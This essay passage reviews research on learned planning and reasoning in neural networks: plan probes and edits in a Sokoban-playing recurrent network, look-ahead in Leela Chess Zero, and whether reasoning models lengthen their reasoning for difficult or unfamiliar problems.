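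When the new task followed a simple rule, the network inferred the rule from the context, made few errors and changed its weights little. When there was no simple rule, it made more errors, and these drove slow learning in its weights. Errors therefore shifted the network from its flexible method towards its slow one, which is the opposite of what happens when deliberate control returns.

Russin's network also differs from Logan's theory, in which each successful calculation adds a memory, because the network retains less when it succeeds by using earlier examples in its context. When the researchers randomly blocked its access to those examples, it learned more slowly and made more errors, but it later remembered more without the context. People show a similar pattern when a heavier load on working memory slows their learning but improves what they retain. The comparison helps us understand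 how flexible learning and habit interact during training, but it is less relevant to a released model, whose parameters usually no longer change.

### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

In-context learning in these experiments mostly means finding a match and copying what goes with it. Planning is closer to what researchers mean by learned optimizers. The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable.

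Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into its next round of processing. The network was rewarded for good play but given no explicit model of the game. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input, to predict for each square whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

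The predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets when laid over the board. The paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network sometimes replaced an attractive but impossible route with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could make the network follow a different plan by changing the internal activity that represented its current one. So the network was using its plans, which successful prediction alone wouldn't have shown.

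In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited the network's plan on difficult levels and measured the effect. Their probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The edits changed the direction of the next push as intended in 49 per cent of cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped a box. The success rate rose to 82 per cent when the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the three alternative directions without obviously trapping the box.

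The network also "paces", moving around and returning to the same position before making a push it can't undo. Its plan changes 60 per cent faster during these cycles than at other times. When the researchers added an action that did nothing and carried a smaller penalty than a move, the network used it for some of its pacing, as expected if pacing serves to gain time. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, and the gain was larger on harder levels.

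Pacing should be selective because each step subtracts 0.1 points, while completing a level earns 10. Ignoring the smaller rewards for individual boxes, six extra steps are worth taking only if they raise the chance of success by more than roughly 6 percentage points, which would be true of only some levels. To pace at the right times, a network would need some sign that its plan was inadequate. Taufeeque and colleagues show only that pacing gives the network time to improve its plan, not that an unfamiliar position triggers pacing.

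As training went on, extra time helped less on medium levels and more on hard ones. Practice seems to have made the medium levels routine, although the network may instead have learned to plan them faster.

The planning also worked on levels larger than those in training. All the training levels measured 10 by 10 squares, and the network's final layers could accept only that size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with their probes, and the rest of the network then solved much larger levels, including one of 13 by 17. This suggests that it had learned a procedure that didn't depend on board size. But the rules and goal were the same, and the researchers had to connect the procedure to new outputs.

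Researchers disagree about whether this planning counts as search. Bush and colleagues say it closely resembles a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues use the term only for a process that generates several plans, evaluates them and picks the best. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search in this sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later identified connections that extend plans forward from boxes and backward from goals, and reduce activity at obstacles. This finding makes the planning easier to understand, but doesn't establish that the network compares complete plans.

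The network plans while it plays ordinary Sokoban levels. Its planning procedure is fairly general, and it can use it on unfamiliar boards, but the experiments don't test whether the network would keep this procedure if most levels no longer required it.

### Look-ahead that a chess network doesn't always follow

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search procedure. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They found that changing the network's internal activity on squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of move. Some parts of the network also carried information between the squares of earlier and later moves. In positions where the network found a single best line, a probe could predict the best move two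 turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative sequences, but that this depends heavily on the position. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where simple heuristics were unlikely to be enough, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

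Look-ahead can also run without determining the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) investigates puzzles it calls "forgotten" and concludes that look-ahead works normally on them, but learned priors, or expectations about which moves are good, override it. Human chess players who settled for a familiar win had hardly examined the better move, whereas the network seems to do the useful calculation before a habit overrides it.

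The general procedure runs alongside the habits, and the habits sometimes have the final influence, which is almost the opposite of holding the procedure in reserve. A network could therefore have a capable planner and still behave as if it had only heuristics, so poor choices on unfamiliar inputs are weak evidence that it lacks one.

### Whether reasoning models think longer when a problem is new

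A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The number of steps can vary, so a model could answer a familiar question quickly and reason for longer about a new one. Longer reasoning on hard questions isn't enough to show that a model does this, because hard questions often differ from easy ones in ways other than familiarity.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models write more on harder questions, but that a model's shorter attempts at the same question tend to be better. The two findings are compatible. For example, a model might average 5,000 words on an easy question and 15,000 on a hard one, but do best on the hard question when it writes only 12,000.

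*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found several competition problems on which the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose and then fell as its reasoning got longer. In multiplication, the model always succeeded when both numbers had at most six digits, however long it reasoned, and almost always failed when both had more than 12. Extra reasoning therefore helped mainly on problems between these extremes.

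To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, researchers need to measure how much work a problem requires. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained transformers on the written steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, as it solved mazes. The number of steps A* takes measures exactly how much work each maze needs. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of the models' reasoning matched this number only loosely, and the few cases where it did match were closer to the training data.

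Palod and Stechly conclude that the models were approximately recalling what they had seen rather than adapting their reasoning to each problem. The influence of familiarity is weak evidence that the models detect novelty. A novelty detector should make reasoning reliably longer on unfamiliar mazes, and a learned pattern that breaks down outside its usual range could also produce the loose match. The models were trained from scratch to imitate one algorithm, so the result is a reason for caution when interpreting reasoning length in larger models, but it does not measure those models directly.

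*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested pairs of models, one with long reasoning and one without, on puzzles of increasing size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. Long reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and both kinds of model failed completely on the largest ones.

The rebuttal, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objects that the tests confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. One puzzle is to move a stack of n disks between pegs, which under the usual rules takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. A model could have the correct procedure and still run out of space to list every move. The acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check the objections independently.

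These objections seriously weaken the claim that the failures reveal a basic limit on reasoning. Neither side settles whether novelty triggers reasoning, because a larger version of the puzzle is longer but not necessarily unfamiliar. The result on small puzzles is more relevant here because it suggests that reasoning at length can be unhelpful when a direct answer would be enough.

### A habit of reasoning or a choice to reason

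Long reasoning may be a prepotent response, since training has rewarded models for producing it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. They sometimes keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, or set aside a correct answer they were given and start again. A mechanism that triggered reasoning only when a quick response was inadequate shouldn't behave this way.

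Errors might still make a model reason for longer. Bush and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes corrects itself partway through a problem. According to the survey, wrong answers also often follow longer reasoning than correct ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found this pattern in questions about what other people believe. Errors clustered among extremely long responses, especially on the most complex set of questions. The study attributes this to unproductive slow thinking, but a model that has already made a mistake may also write more as it tries to recover. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could insert either a mistake or an equally long change without one into sound reasoning, then compare what the model writes next.

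A similar experiment could test whether a network reasons out of habit, in response to difficulty, or in response to novelty. Researchers would need to know how much work each problem required and how closely it resembled the training data. The simplest versions of the three explanations make different predictions about the length of reasoning.

| Explanation | Familiar and easy | Familiar and hard | Unfamiliar and easy | Unfamiliar and hard |
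|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of long reasoning | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| Response to difficulty | Short | Long | Short | Long |
| Response to novelty | Short | Short | Long | Long |

Familiar hard problems and unfamiliar easy ones are the most informative cases for separating the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity. Ordinary benchmarks contain too few of either to do this well, because hard problems are often unusual too.

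Developers can also train a model to choose whether to reason before answering, by rewarding correct answers and penalizing length. As with the expected value of control, the model should then reason only when the likely improvement outweighs the penalty. It has to estimate that improvement before it starts reasoning, using cues that were reliable in training. If short questions were usually easy, it could learn to answer them directly. It would then save time on familiar questions and appear to judge difficulty well, but it would give a quick, confident and wrong answer to a short question with an unfamiliar catch.
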